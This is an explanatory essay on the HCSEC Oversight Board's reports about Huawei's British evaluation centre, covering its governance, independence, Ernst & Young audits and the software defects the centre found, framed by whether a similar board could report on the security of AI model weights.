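# The HCSEC Oversight Board's Reports on Huawei, and Whether a Similar Board Could Report on the Security of AI Model Weights

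## Huawei in British networks and the board set up to watch its evaluation centre

The Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) in Banbury, Oxfordshire, inspected telecoms equipment made by the Chinese company Huawei. Huawei owned and paid for the centre, and the inspectors were British staff with government security clearance. The HCSEC Oversight Board, a British body set up in 2014, judged how well they did this work. Its chair was a senior official from GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency. The board published seven annual reports between 2015 and 2021, then stopped publishing them.

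The board's fifth report, *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2019* (2019), stated that the centre's work had revealed "serious and systematic defects" in Huawei's software engineering and cyber security competence. Most of the large British operators (companies, such as BT or Vodafone, that run telecoms networks) were by then using Huawei equipment daily. So officials from an intelligence agency were publicly naming a manufacturer and saying that working parts of the national infrastructure were badly engineered. The board, which included Huawei executives, agreed the text unanimously. The report also included the view of Britain's cyber security agency that Chinese state interference had not caused the defects.

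An arrangement like this might suit other companies, such as AI developers, whose security matters to people who can never inspect it. AI developers have to protect their model weights, the numbers a model learns in training, because whoever copies the weights can run the model. Whether a similar board could report on that protection depends a good deal on why this one was set up the way it was, which goes back to a contract that BT put out to tender in 2003.

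### How Huawei entered BT's network

BT was planning its 21st Century Network, a £10 billion project to move all its traffic, including landline calls, from copper wires to fibre optic cable. Huawei, founded in 1987 by former Chinese army officer Ren Zhengfei, wanted to supply some of the equipment. The fullest public account of what happened next is the Intelligence and Security Committee's *Foreign involvement in the Critical National Infrastructure* (2013). The committee's members are parliamentarians who oversee the British intelligence agencies and have access to classified material.

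BT told officials about Huawei's interest in 2003. The government had no formal procedure for weighing such concerns, so a group of officials from several departments considered whether to block the contract. The Cabinet Office at first told the committee that those officials had found no legal means of doing so. It later acknowledged that the Telecommunications Act 1984 gave the government the power, and that officials knew this but thought the consequences of using it would be too serious. They feared damage to trade and diplomacy, and a compensation claim from BT that might reach hundreds of millions of pounds. In 2004 the government's Intelligence and Security Co-ordinator offered BT technical help and left the choice of supplier to the company as a commercial matter.

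In March 2005 a government body responsible for infrastructure security advised operators not to use equipment from an untrusted supplier. BT gave Huawei the contract that December. (The HCSEC Oversight Board's *1st Annual Report 2015* (2015) dates Huawei's successful bid to 2004, but the committee's chronology is more detailed.) Ministers heard of the security concern only in January 2006, when officials asked the Home Secretary to let them help BT monitor Huawei's work. The Trade and Industry Secretary, Patricia Hewitt, had already discussed the contract with BT as a competition issue, but officials did not take the chance to raise security with her. Installation of the equipment began in January 2007.

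The intelligence agencies were worried about software. A modern router is a computer, and its programs determine what it does with the traffic passing through it. Programmers write those programs as source code, a text close enough to English that a trained reader can follow it and spot mistakes. Another program then translates the source code into a binary, which the machine can run but people can read only with great effort. An inspector therefore wants both the source code and proof that the binary in the network came from it.

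A vulnerability is a flaw that an attacker can exploit, whether it was introduced by mistake or planted on purpose. Even an honest mistake is dangerous, because a third party can exploit it. The HCSEC Oversight Board's 2019 report said that an attacker who knew of such flaws in Huawei's equipment and could reach them might stop part of a network from working, access users' traffic, or reconfigure the equipment. The government's Joint Intelligence Committee had earlier warned that China might be able to intercept or disrupt traffic in this way, and that an attack would be very hard to detect. GCHQ told the Intelligence and Security Committee in 2008 that the software had over a million lines of code, too many for anyone reading it to be sure of finding every flaw.

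### The centre in Banbury

For some years BT managed the risk itself, with GCHQ's help. Then Huawei began to win contracts with other operators, which had not built up the same defences. The UK Government's *Government Response to the Intelligence and Security Committee's Report of Session 2013-14* (2013) explains that a dedicated centre came only in 2010 because it was meant to give those operators the kind of protection BT already had.

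In February 2010 the government raised its concerns with Huawei's British subsidiary and proposed an evaluation centre. Huawei agreed, the two sides set out the arrangements in writing, and the centre opened that November. Its main task was to examine hardware and software upgrades before operators installed them, because GCHQ's specialists thought malicious code was most likely to be hidden in an upgrade. It would also sample new products at random, but it was not intended to examine every item bound for Britain.

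Inspectors who read a company's source code learn where its products are weak, so the centre's staff needed a security clearance, an official decision after background checks that a person can be trusted with secrets. The level they needed was called Developed Vetting. The HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2018* (2018) explains that members of the intelligence services must hold this level, and that government requires it for frequent, uncontrolled access to classified information. Obtaining it typically took six months, during which new recruits worked under escort.

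The centre was slow to become useful. Huawei's headquarters hesitated to let all of its code leave China, and the inspectors did not receive any platform code, the common software on which individual products are built, until March 2012, sixteen months after the centre opened. That spring the centre had 18 staff. Operators did not have to use it, and the Intelligence and Security Committee found that three of the five with Huawei products did.

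The centre was one of several safeguards GCHQ relied on. GCHQ wanted operators to design their networks so that an intruder could do little and would be easy to notice. It also wanted them to write security requirements into their contracts with Huawei, though it regarded the contracts as the weakest of the safeguards. GCHQ did its own technical work to check and build on the centre's findings.

### The committee's criticism and the review that followed

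In its June 2013 report, the committee said it was shocked that officials had not informed ministers. Its other main complaint was that Huawei ran the centre. Members had assumed that Huawei paid for it and GCHQ ran it. They objected that the company was in effect policing itself, and recommended that GCHQ employ the staff. If that proved impossible, they wanted, "as an absolute minimum", a formal duty on GCHQ to oversee and audit the centre's work and a role for government in choosing its staff. They also asked the National Security Adviser, the Prime Minister's senior official on security matters, to review the centre urgently.

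The UK Government replied in July. It accepted that officials should have informed ministers about the BT contract, but rejected the claim that nothing had improved since. It said the National Security Council, a forum of ministers created in 2010, could now consider such cases. It also agreed to the review.

Kim Darroch, then National Security Adviser, finished the review in December. The published summary, *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre* (2013), draws on visits to the centre, interviews with the main parties and documents. Darroch concluded that the centre was working well, and that the vulnerabilities it had found so far could be explained as genuine design weaknesses or coding errors. He left the staff employed by Huawei, mainly to preserve their access to the company's equipment, code and engineers.

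He rejected the committee's main request, that an intelligence agency carry out the inspections, but adopted almost all of its fallback proposals. GCHQ would lead the appointment of the centre's senior managers and chair the selection panel. A small board, chaired by GCHQ with Huawei as deputy chair, would set the centre's objectives each year and review its performance. The review would include a technical assessment led by GCHQ and an audit, by vetted outside auditors, of whether the centre was still independent of Huawei's headquarters. Informal understandings about how promptly Huawei had to supply equipment and code would be made formal.

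The board began work in early 2014 under Ciaran Martin, the GCHQ director general responsible for cyber security. It had eleven members in its first year. Six, including Martin, were officials from GCHQ, the Cabinet Office, the Home Office and the business department. Three came from Huawei: Ryan Ding, an executive director of the parent company, as deputy chair; an executive director of the British subsidiary; and the centre's managing director. The other two were executives from BT and Vodafone. They sat as industry experts rather than company delegates, and were expected to leave the room if a discussion touched on a commercial interest.

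The terms of reference in the HCSEC Oversight Board's first report required members to work by consensus, but gave GCHQ the final decision if they disagreed. The board was to stay out of the daily running of the centre, and it had no say over Huawei's commercial dealings with operators or over products with no bearing on national security. By the time of the board's *Annual Report 2016* (2016), the description of its remit also included a clause that let GCHQ determine, at its "sole and absolute discretion", which products affected national security.

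### Who reported to whom

The centre, the board and the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) are easy to confuse, especially because some people serve in more than one of them.

The centre took Huawei's products apart to look for flaws. The board's job was to judge, without inspecting any equipment itself, whether the centre was independent, competent and effective, and to advise the National Security Adviser accordingly.

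The NCSC is the government's cyber security agency and a part of GCHQ. It dates from 2016, according to the NCSC's *2018 Annual Review* (2018), and it took over the role that GCHQ had played until then. In that role, it led for the government in technical dealings with Huawei, sponsored the clearances of the centre's staff, approved the centre's yearly programme of inspections and reviewed its technical competence. The board described the technical section of its 2019 report as the NCSC's report to the board. The board's judgements on the quality of Huawei's engineering therefore came largely from the NCSC, whose chief executive chaired the board that adopted them.

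Detailed findings and overall judgements were reported through different channels. The centre sent its results on particular products directly to the operators, who were supposed to consider them when managing their own risks. It also sent the results to GCHQ (later the NCSC) and to Huawei's developers, who were responsible for fixing the faults. In 2014, the centre gave Huawei's research and development teams in China more than 100 reports on security measurements and practices that concerned it.

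The board's annual report went to the National Security Adviser, who passed it to the National Security Council and informed the Intelligence and Security Committee. The Adviser could then give assurance to ministers, to Parliament and "ultimately the general public". Assurance here means justified confidence, given by one party to another, that a stated condition holds. In 2015 and 2016 the board wrote that the Adviser would provide assurance "that the risks are being well managed", but by 2018 it had replaced "that" with "as to whether".

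Darroch's summary provided for the committee to receive summaries of the yearly reviews, and the terms of reference left distribution to the National Security Adviser, but neither document required publication. In its first year the board considered what it could usefully tell Parliament and, through Parliament, the public, and it chose the annual report as the main way to do so. The Register (2015), a technology news site, remarked that the first report was mainly there to confirm that the centre was properly run, and did not discuss the technology or threats under investigation. That was a little harsh, since the board did give the number of inspections and list the kinds of tool the centre had built, but the report described no particular defect.

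### The seven reports

| Report | Date | Chair | Period covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | March 2015 | Ciaran Martin, GCHQ | 2014–15 |
| Second | May 2016 | Ciaran Martin, GCHQ | 2015–16 |
| Third | July 2017 | Ciaran Martin, NCSC | 2016–17 |
| Fourth | July 2018 | Ciaran Martin, NCSC | 2017–18 |
| Fifth | March 2019 | Ciaran Martin, NCSC | January to December 2018 |
| Sixth | September 2020 | Ciaran Martin, NCSC | January to December 2019 |
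| Seventh | June 2021 | Lindy Cameron, NCSC | January to December 2020 |

The dates come from the reports' covers, except for the third report's, which is the month of publication given on the government's page for the HCSEC Oversight Board's *Huawei cyber security evaluation centre* (2017). From the fifth report on, the period is when the centre did its technical work; the board's meetings followed a slightly different calendar.

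The sixth report, the HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2020* (2020), came out late. In its foreword, the board blamed the pandemic and the work of analysing American sanctions on Huawei. The report stops at the end of 2019, so it leaves out the government's 2020 changes to its Huawei policy, and the board noted that it had no part in those decisions. Cameron succeeded Martin as head of the NCSC in October 2020. By the time of the HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2021* (2021), the centre had a new legal owner, Cyber Security Evaluations Limited, whose indirect parent was still Huawei.

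## Whether a centre paid for by Huawei could be independent of it

Huawei paid for the centre and employed everyone who worked there. In 2013 the Intelligence and Security Committee thought this reason enough to reject the arrangement. It wrote that letting a company police itself was "highly unlikely either to provide, or to be seen to be providing" the assurance Britain needed. The first objection here is that inspectors who depend on a company for their salaries may go easy on it. The second is that even if the inspectors are scrupulous, outsiders can't tell, so a clean report won't reassure them.

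These objections hold better for some parts of the inspectors' work than for others. Huawei and the government divided control over who paid and employed the inspectors, who managed them, which products they examined, who received their findings and how disagreements were settled. Each controlled some of these alone, and a few required both to agree.

### The government's case for letting Huawei employ the staff

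GCHQ defended the arrangement before the committee, saying that vetting had already kept some people from getting jobs at the centre, and that the director, a former GCHQ deputy director, fully controlled hiring and the budget. None of the technical staff depended on anyone in China for pay or promotion. GCHQ also saw advantages in having Huawei employ the inspectors. As employees, they had more influence over the company's engineers than an outside contractor would, and they could use its internal database of known defects, which Huawei almost never opened to third parties.

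The committee was not persuaded. It replied that influence over the engineers might lead to better software but would not protect Britain against deliberately planted flaws. It also objected that GCHQ had compared Huawei employees with outside contractors, when the committee was proposing GCHQ's own staff. On the database, the committee inferred from "almost never" that Huawei sometimes gave third parties access, and said the commercial reasons for keeping other companies out would not apply to an intelligence agency.

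In his review, the National Security Adviser, Kim Darroch, acknowledged that Huawei's employment of the centre's staff appeared to create conflicts of interest, but gave three reasons for keeping the arrangement.

His main reason was access to Huawei's products, code and engineers. This is a reason to tolerate a conflict of interest, but it doesn't remove it. It also assumes that Huawei would have shown outsiders less, which was plausible because the company took part by agreement. But as the committee had noted, the Telecommunications Act 1984 also let the government require access to source code. Officials, however, had already judged the Act too costly to use against the BT contract.

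Being employed by Huawei also did not guarantee the inspectors complete access to its code. According to the HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2018* (2018), Huawei's headquarters had been sending the centre only a subset of the source code in its repositories. Huawei delivered the code again in 2017, and the inspectors found that every new package contained more than the old one.

Darroch's next reason was that Huawei had non-disclosure agreements with hundreds of suppliers, which would complicate access for anyone who was not a Huawei employee. The committee wanted GCHQ to staff the centre unless there were "insuperable obstacles". The agreements were a real practical difficulty, but not an insuperable one as Darroch described them.

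Finally, he warned that taxpayers might face commercial risk or even legal liability if GCHQ put itself between Huawei and the British telecoms market. Presumably Huawei could sue over a product that officials had delayed, or an operator could sue over one they had approved. The published text does not explain this, but the government released only an executive summary of the National Security Adviser's *Huawei cyber security review* (2013), so any fuller argument stayed private. The warning is about protecting public money and has no bearing on whether the inspectors were independent.

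None of this addressed the committee's worry about appearances, so Darroch relied on outside oversight for that. GCHQ, and later the NCSC, vetted the staff, led the senior appointments, decided which products mattered to national security and had the final say on the board. The terms of reference, printed in full in the board's 2018 report, also required the government to pay for the yearly audit.

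### Money, jobs and appointments

The HCSEC Oversight Board's *1st Annual Report 2015* (2015) described the centre as a part of Huawei whose staff had corporate responsibilities, but whose "primary obligation" was to meet GCHQ's requirements. Huawei and the centre agreed the budget each year. GCHQ had told the committee that senior Huawei staff sometimes objected to the cost of the arrangement, but the company does not seem to have kept the centre short of money. It paid for a larger building. The Board's *Annual Report 2019* (2019) put the centre's 2018 budget at 160 per cent of the previous year's, although moving costs and other one-off charges explain part of the rise. Auditors who looked at 2017 found no evidence that Huawei had restricted spending, but they found it hard to verify whether the centre had kept to its budget, because it had not documented changes clearly and Huawei's finance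 system showed higher spending than the centre's own records.

Huawei's ownership of the centre caused another kind of problem in May 2019, when the United States put Huawei's British subsidiary on its Entity List, a register of organisations that American firms may not supply without a licence. The centre was then part of that subsidiary, so the sanctions also applied to it and reduced its productivity. A government inspectorate would not have been subject to them. In November 2020, by agreement between Huawei and the NCSC, the centre moved to Cyber Security Evaluations Limited, which was not on the list. The HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2021* (2021) described this as the only option for keeping the centre running.

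The centre had more freedom in managing its staff. The HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2016* (2016) describes the centre's own system of job roles and promotions, which it ran from 2014. Managers inside the centre assessed each person twice a year. The system still used Huawei's grades, and twice a year the centre exchanged some information about grades, performance and pay with the company, under the managing director's control. The system stopped applying to inspectors who took jobs elsewhere in Huawei.

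Vetting gave GCHQ, and later the NCSC, a veto over every recruit. Three people who had started work at the centre failed their clearance in 2017, and another did in 2018; the centre removed all four. But vetting checks whether someone can be trusted with secrets. A person can pass it and still be reluctant to criticise an employer.

The best-documented appointment is David Pollington's, who became managing director in March 2015. Huawei drafted the job specification and GCHQ agreed it. A recruitment firm found candidates, and Huawei and GCHQ together picked three to interview. Ciaran Martin of GCHQ chaired the panel, which also included GCHQ's technical director, Ian Levy, and Huawei's global cyber security officer, John Suffolk, a former senior British civil servant. Pollington came from Microsoft and already held the necessary clearance. He then travelled to Shenzhen, where Huawei ratified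 the appointment. GCHQ also had to negotiate with Huawei so that the company's usual probation rules did not delay his authority to spend money. GCHQ led the process, as Darroch had recommended, but Huawei took part at every stage.

### Choosing the products and receiving the results

Each year the operators, the NCSC and the centre drew up a list of products to inspect, and one of two senior NCSC technical officials approved it. This stopped any one operator from using commercial pressure to fill the programme with its own equipment. Huawei's headquarters had no formal part in choosing the products. The NCSC wanted the centre to inspect every relevant product at least once every two years.

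In 2020 the board reported that "a contractual matter" had in practice limited the NCSC's freedom to choose which products to inspect. The matter arose from uncertainty about the Telecommunications (Security) Bill, then before Parliament, which was going to change how the government controlled high-risk suppliers. The board did not disclose what the contract was, who the parties were or which products were affected. It plainly took the matter seriously, saying four times in one report that the NCSC's discretion "should not be constrained legally or practically". It also recorded that Huawei understood its position, but did not say that Huawei agreed. This was probably the most serious of the known lapses, because an inspectorate that cannot choose what to inspect may never examine the products that matter.

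Huawei also controlled how quickly the inspectors got what they asked for. It had 12 weeks to supply hardware and 30 days to supply source code. In 2017 it delivered four hardware requests late, and the centre told the auditors that the limits were "aspirational" and that its schedule allowed for delays. The HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2020* (2020) states that in 2019 Huawei was late with five of 30 hardware requests and three of 27 software requests. One of the late software deliveries held up a scheduled review until the managing director intervened. In 2020 Huawei was late with six of nine hardware requests.

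The auditors did not suggest that Huawei was stalling, and the board was satisfied that the delays in 2020 had not affected the centre's work. The board said it could accept "small deviations" as long as they did not affect that work. But six out of nine is hard to call small, and auditors had by then raised the problem four years in a row.

Each inspection report was supposed to reach the NCSC and the operators before anyone at Huawei outside the centre could read it, because the company might otherwise have pressed for changes. In 2019 the centre released three reports to Huawei early. The inspectors had rated all the flaws in them as low impact. The centre then changed its software so that nobody could generate Huawei's copy until a copy for the NCSC and the operators existed, and all the copies went out together.

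### Seats on the board and the last word

The board had eleven members both in its first year and in 2018, but the number of officials fell from six to five. The five in 2018 were Martin and the NCSC's technical director, plus one official each from the Cabinet Office, the Home Office and the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport. Huawei had four seats. Ryan Ding was still deputy chair, and the other three members were the managing director of the British subsidiary, its communications director and the centre's own managing director. BT and Vodafone had one seat each. Officials therefore no longer had a majority, and if the board had decided matters by vote, Huawei and the operators together could have defeated them.

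GCHQ had the final say on the board, which did not decide matters by vote, so Huawei could not block a critical report. The National Security Adviser appointed the chair, who invited the other members. This gave the government firm control over the board's judgements.

It had less control over the rules. To change the terms of reference, the board had to put the change on its agenda, circulate the text at least seven working days ahead, discuss it face to face and reach a consensus. Then every member had to confirm the final wording in writing. On the natural reading, Huawei, BT or Vodafone could each veto any change. The terms also required the chair and deputy chair to agree on the auditor, so Huawei could veto the choice of auditor, who checked whether Huawei was interfering with the centre.

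The published reports give no sign that Huawei ever used either veto, and the board wrote every year from 2018 to 2021 that the terms had not changed. Still, if Huawei had refused stricter rules that the government wanted, the government would have had to impose them from outside, for instance through legislation.

### Seven audits by Ernst & Young

The accounting firm Ernst & Young carried out all seven of the yearly audits. GCHQ had approached three firms in 2014 and asked each to recommend a suitable standard and process. The auditors worked to ISAE 3000, an international standard for what accountants call "assurance" work on subjects other than past financial statements. They agreed the scope, ran a rehearsal, and then did the full audit around the turn of the year. All the auditors held Developed Vetting clearance.

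The auditors looked at the centre's finances, its handling of staff, its purchasing, the planning of inspections, the cooperation it received from the rest of Huawei, and the reporting of results. For each, they checked whether the centre had procedures to prevent undue influence by Huawei and whether people followed them. The full audit report was confidential under the terms of reference, but the board published a summary every year.

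| Audit | Findings | Subjects |
|---|---|---|
| First (2014) | No major concerns | Advice to watch how quickly staff obtained clearance |
| Second (2015) | Four low-priority, two advisory | Advisory notes on cleaners and recruitment agencies |
| Third (2016) | One low, two advisory | No record that the NCSC had approved the inspection plan |
| Fourth (2017) | Two low, two advisory | The same missing approval; no formal sign-off of the budget by all senior managers; late deliveries; poor tracking of spending |
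| Fifth (2018) | One low, two advisory | Late deliveries; lapsed weekly progress reports; gaps in records |
| Sixth (2019) | Three, without published ratings | Late deliveries; early release of three reports; an error in a probation record |
| Seventh (2020) | Four, without published ratings | Lapsed letter of authority; three staff awaiting clearance; missed monthly progress updates; late deliveries |

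Most of these findings are routine for an office audit. The exception concerns the letter of authority, without which the managing director could not run the centre's finances, staffing and purchasing, because those powers were delegated to him by Huawei. The letter in force for most of 2020 expired on 20 December, and Huawei had not issued another when the auditors made their checks. The board described this as a delay that Huawei had since put right, and concluded that none of the year's findings had affected the centre's independence. That may well be right, but the centre's independence rested on powers that Huawei had delegated for a fixed period, and the centre depended on Huawei to renew them.

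The board had also agreed to leave a good deal out of the audits. The auditors did not judge the centre's technical ability or the quality of its tests. They did not check who could enter the building or get into its computer systems, which are two obvious ways for a company to interfere with an inspectorate. Government security teams did separately assess the new building as secure enough. The auditors also gave no opinion on whether the overall model was appropriate, so the audits did not address the committee's original objection.

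There is also evidence that the audits could miss problems within their scope. One of the six subjects was cooperation from the rest of Huawei, yet in the year when the board reported that Huawei had been sending only part of its source code, the only weakness the auditors rated was the missing approval of the inspection plan. The contractual matter of 2020 was not among their findings either. A clean audit was decent evidence that the centre followed its procedures, but much weaker evidence that it was independent of Huawei.

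### The NCSC's interest in the result

These safeguards all concern Huawei's influence, but the NCSC also had a stake in the verdict. It designed and ran the government's strategy for managing Huawei, in which the centre played a large part. It also approved the inspections, reviewed the centre's competence and supplied the chair of the board that judged the result. In the first year, when GCHQ still held all these roles, the board accepted the quality of the centre's technical work "on GCHQ's advice".

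If the centre had been doing poor work, the NCSC would have had to admit that its own strategy was failing. The NCSC reviewed the centre favourably year after year, usually calling its expertise world class, and in 2018 it cited the centre's continued discovery of flaws as proof. Those discoveries show that the inspectors could find flaws, but not how many they missed. Nobody outside GCHQ published an assessment of the centre's competence, and Ernst & Young had agreed not to make one.

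However, the NCSC needed the inspections to be good. It advised operators about their security, and a serious flaw that the centre had missed would have embarrassed it more than a critical report would. It was also willing to report bad news about the strategy. In 2018 it told the board that it was less confident that it and the centre could provide long-term technical assurance about Huawei. But it blamed Huawei's engineering, not the centre, and still believed that this model of assurance was the best one available.

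A separate reviewer might have been hard to find. Darroch noted in 2013 that Britain seemed to have too few people with the right skills to fill the posts at the centre, at GCHQ and in government departments. Anyone qualified to check the inspectors' work was quite likely to be at GCHQ already. This shortage explains why GCHQ had so many roles, but outsiders still had to rely on its judgement of how good the centre was.

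The best evidence that the inspectors were independent of Huawei is that they repeatedly reported flaws in its products, and their findings led the board to say publicly that it could give only limited assurance. Huawei kept paying them. The centre had 38 staff at the end of 2018, the year the board first put that verdict in its summary, and 39 at the end of both 2019 and 2020. This answers much of the committee's fear that employees would go easy on the company, but it doesn't fully address the committee's other concern, about flaws planted on purpose. The NCSC did not believe that Chinese state interference had caused the defects, so as far as the public record goes, the inspectors never had to decide whether to report their employer for sabotage.

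## What the centre inspected and the defects it found

Most of the flaws the inspectors reported were ordinary programming mistakes. They mattered because there were so many, often in parts of the equipment that outsiders could reach, and because the way Huawei wrote and assembled its software kept producing more. The centre understood this only gradually. Much of the evidence emerged while the inspectors were trying to prove that the source code they were reading was the code running in British networks.

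### Product and solution evaluations

In a product evaluation, the inspectors tested one product, or a small set of related ones, without considering the network it would go into. In a solution evaluation, they recreated part of an operator's network in Banbury, using the operator's real settings where possible, and looked for ways to attack it.

The HCSEC Oversight Board gave its fullest account of both methods in 2016. Product evaluations were fairly mechanical. The inspectors tested how robustly the product handled messages from outside, checked that it had the security settings Huawei declared for it, and ran automatic scans of its source code. They also used tools the centre had written for Huawei's products. The centre mostly used these evaluations for updates to equipment it already knew and for equipment an attacker would struggle to reach.

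Inspectors began a solution evaluation by listing "areas of interest", based on what the operator told them about its network and on flaws they had already reported, including flaws in other products that shared code with the ones under test. They revised the list as they went. Solution evaluations took much more time and skill, and from 2012 the centre aimed to complete four a year.

Huawei had too much code for anyone to read in full, so the centre relied heavily on its tools. According to the HCSEC Oversight Board's first report, the tools the centre built in 2014 included one that searched the whole code base for repeats of a known flaw, and others that traced how data from outside might travel through a program and do harm. The centre also found some problems using simpler, widely available scanners while it was trying out product evaluations, up to 2015. Huawei could presumably have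 run these scanners itself.

From 2015, the operators, the NCSC and the centre used a scoring scheme to choose which products the centre would inspect each year. The scheme rated each type of equipment by how much damage a flaw could do and how likely an attacker was to exploit it. The ratings took account of how widely operators used the equipment, how sensitive the information passing through it was, and how easily an attacker could reach it. The scheme rated the radio access network, which connects phones to the rest of the network, as a large risk, so the centre put a large effort into it. Board members did not normally see the full list of products, because it would have revealed when each operator planned to launch new services, and two members worked for BT and Vodafone.

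### Staff and output

The centre's output grew much faster than its staff. In 2014 it had 25 staff and completed five product evaluations and four solution evaluations. It had 30 staff by early 2016 and almost 40 by the end of 2018.

| Year | Product evaluations | Solution evaluations |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 27 | 3 |
| 2018 | 39 | 3 |
| 2019 | 42 | 4 |
| 2020 | 24 | 5 |

As a rough measure of effort, the centre had about 2.8 staff per evaluation in 2014 (25 ÷ 9) and about 0.85 in 2019 (39 ÷ 46), when it also wrote extra reports on particular problems. The NCSC credited better tools for the higher output per person, and thought they had made the analysis deeper as well as quicker. But the centre had also shifted towards the simpler product evaluations, so it probably examined each of the 42 products in 2019 less closely than the handful in 2014.

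The fall in 2020 was largely due to the pandemic. The core work was so sensitive that inspectors could do it only inside the centre's secure building, and distancing rules limited how many could be there.

Hiring was slow throughout. Between April and December 2015 the centre received 359 applications, interviewed 29 people face to face and made 12 offers. Nine people accepted, but one withdrew before starting. In 2019 six people resigned, and staff numbers fell to 34 before recovering. The centre had the budget for 40 staff, plus two more for work on binary equivalence.

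### Why inspectors need to rebuild the product

Binary equivalence is a demonstration that the source code inspected produces the same working program as the one installed in the network. It takes four steps:

1. Huawei gives the centre the source code for a particular version of a product, together with the build environment: the compiler (the translating program), its settings, and the other tools and components that go into the product.
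2. The centre runs the build itself in Banbury and obtains a binary.
3. The inspectors compare this binary with the one that Huawei's developers in China built and released to customers. The two need not be identical, because a build may, for example, stamp the current date into the file. But the inspectors have to be able to explain the differences.
4. They confirm that the operator has installed the released version.

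If any step fails, inspectors can prove little about the network by reading the source code. A company could deliberately hand over clean code and install a different program, or it could send incomplete or outdated code by mistake. Inspectors could still find real flaws by testing the equipment itself, as the centre did, but they could not conclude that a flaw missing from the source code was also missing from the network. An inspector who judged an AI developer's security from the company's own documents, without checking them against the systems in use, would have the same problem.

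A binary can match its source code perfectly even if the program is badly written. The HCSEC Oversight Board pointed out in 2019 that linking the two gives no assurance about the quality or security of either.

### Software that would not build twice

The centre first tried to demonstrate binary equivalence in 2011, and failed. The HCSEC Oversight Board explained in 2020 that this was because Huawei had delivered only part of the source code. A team at headquarters had been selecting only the code for the features that British operators had bought. This sounds more like a delivery practice than an attempt to hide something, and the board did not suggest otherwise. Still, the inspectors had spent years reading code that was too incomplete to reproduce the programs in the network.

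In its 2016 report the board wrote only that the centre's initial work on binary equivalence "shows promise". That December, Huawei promised to supply full source code and build environments. The board disclosed the problem in 2017, but its July report to the National Security Adviser still concluded that the centre had met its obligations to provide assurance. Huawei finished resending the code three months before a December 2017 deadline. In 2020 the board wrote that Huawei appeared to have provided full code for British products since 2017.

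Having all the code was not enough, because Huawei's own engineers could not reliably repeat their builds. The engineers analysed four products from different parts of the company and found the same problem in each. The HCSEC Oversight Board reported in July 2018 that, after a lot of work, Huawei and the centre could now rebuild one of the four from source code to the released version. This was a broadband head end, which sits at the operator's end of customers' broadband lines. The board expected the other three to be ready in the first half of 2018 and every remaining product by mid-2020.

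By March 2019 this looked optimistic. No British operator had been able to install the rebuilt broadband product, because it depended on versions of other software that their networks did not have. Huawei had delivered binaries for the other three products, but the centre had not finished checking them.

The centre had also investigated why the builds were so hard to repeat. Huawei's developers built software inside virtual machines, simulated computers that should be clean at the start of each build, but many of these contained old source code and leftovers from previous builds. Some tools were long out of support, and some could produce different binaries from the same source code. Components with the same version number differed significantly. When a product moved to a newer version, some of its components reverted to older versions.

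Huawei had reason to expect these findings. GCHQ had first demanded proper control over source code and build tools in 2010, and the company had been investing in it since then. The centre described many of the same problems in a 2016 report, but Huawei rejected the findings. By 2019 the NCSC had concluded that the problems ran across the company's product lines, and it had limited confidence that Huawei knew what was in any given build. Operators therefore couldn't be confident that a flaw fixed in one build had also been fixed in the others, and some serious flaws that the centre had reported persisted in later versions.

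In 2019 the centre verified binary equivalence for eight product builds. The NCSC welcomed this but did not think it would last, because Huawei was still achieving equivalence through a special project for Britain. The NCSC wanted it to be a routine result of how Huawei built software. Eight builds was also a small number, since the centre evaluated 42 products that year and operators often ran different versions of the same product. Four operators, for example, ran five versions of Huawei's 5G base station between them. Huawei said these all came from one global product line, but the NCSC had seen no evidence of this, so the centre had to analyse each version and could not rely on inspections in other countries.

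Huawei promised binary equivalence for all official releases of its network products sold in Britain from December 2020. The HCSEC Oversight Board's last published report again gave the figure as eight builds, for 2020, and described this as in line with expectations. It did not say whether these were eight new builds.

### Two versions of a base station

At its meeting in June 2018, the board asked the centre to compare two major versions of the software for Huawei's LTE eNodeB, a 4G base station. Huawei had been trying to improve its development process, and the later version was supposed to reflect the improvements. The comparison was a good test of them because the product and the inspectors stayed the same. In 2019, the board published two detailed examples from the results.

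One defect concerned OpenSSL, a free library of code that programs use to encrypt their connections. It often handles data from strangers, so flaws in it can be serious, and products need to keep up with its fixes. That is easy if a product contains one copy of the library, but if it contains dozens, the developers have to find and update every one.

| OpenSSL in the base station | Earlier version | Later version |
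|---|---|---|
| Full copies | 70, from 4 releases | 6, from 2 releases |
| Partial copies | 304, from 14 releases | 17, from 3 releases |
| Small fragments | from 10 releases | still present |

Full copies fell by 91 per cent and partial copies by 94 per cent, but the later version still appeared to contain code open to ten publicly disclosed vulnerabilities, some dating back to 2006. These vulnerabilities matter more than the number of copies, because an attacker needs only one flawed copy and can look up published flaws instead of finding new ones. The board did not state whether an attacker could have reached the vulnerable code in a working base station.

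The other example concerned the way programs copy data in memory. The standard C function for this, memcpy, copies as many bytes as the programmer specifies, whether or not they fit in the destination. If they don't fit, the surplus overwrites whatever comes next in memory, and an attacker who controls the data may be able to crash the machine or take it over. Safer variants also take the size of the destination and won't copy more than it can hold. From 2013, Huawei had a mandatory coding standard that prohibited the unsafe functions.

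The inspectors examined the binary for one of the base station's processing boards, which handles communication from untrusted sources. They counted over 5,000 direct calls to safe functions similar to memcpy and over 600 to unsafe ones, so about 11 per cent of the calls were to unsafe functions. They also counted safe and unsafe calls for functions that copy text and functions that compose it from a template.

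| Type of function | Safe calls | Unsafe calls | Unsafe share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying memory | over 5,000 | over 600 | about 11% |
| Copying text | over 1,400 | over 400 | about 22% |
| Composing text | over 2,000 | almost 200 | about 9% |

Together these make roughly 1,200 unsafe calls out of 9,600, or one in eight. Not all of them would have been exploitable, since a programmer can check the length of the data before copying it. But the count left out indirect calls, and the inspectors found that developers also frequently misused the safe functions.

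Some of the source code was misleading as well. C allows programmers to define macros, which replace one piece of text with another before the compiler translates the program. The inspectors found macros with "safe" in their names that took the size of the destination as an input, ignored it and called ordinary memcpy. Other macros called a safe function but gave it the amount of data to copy instead of the size of the destination. The function then compared that amount with itself, so the check always passed.

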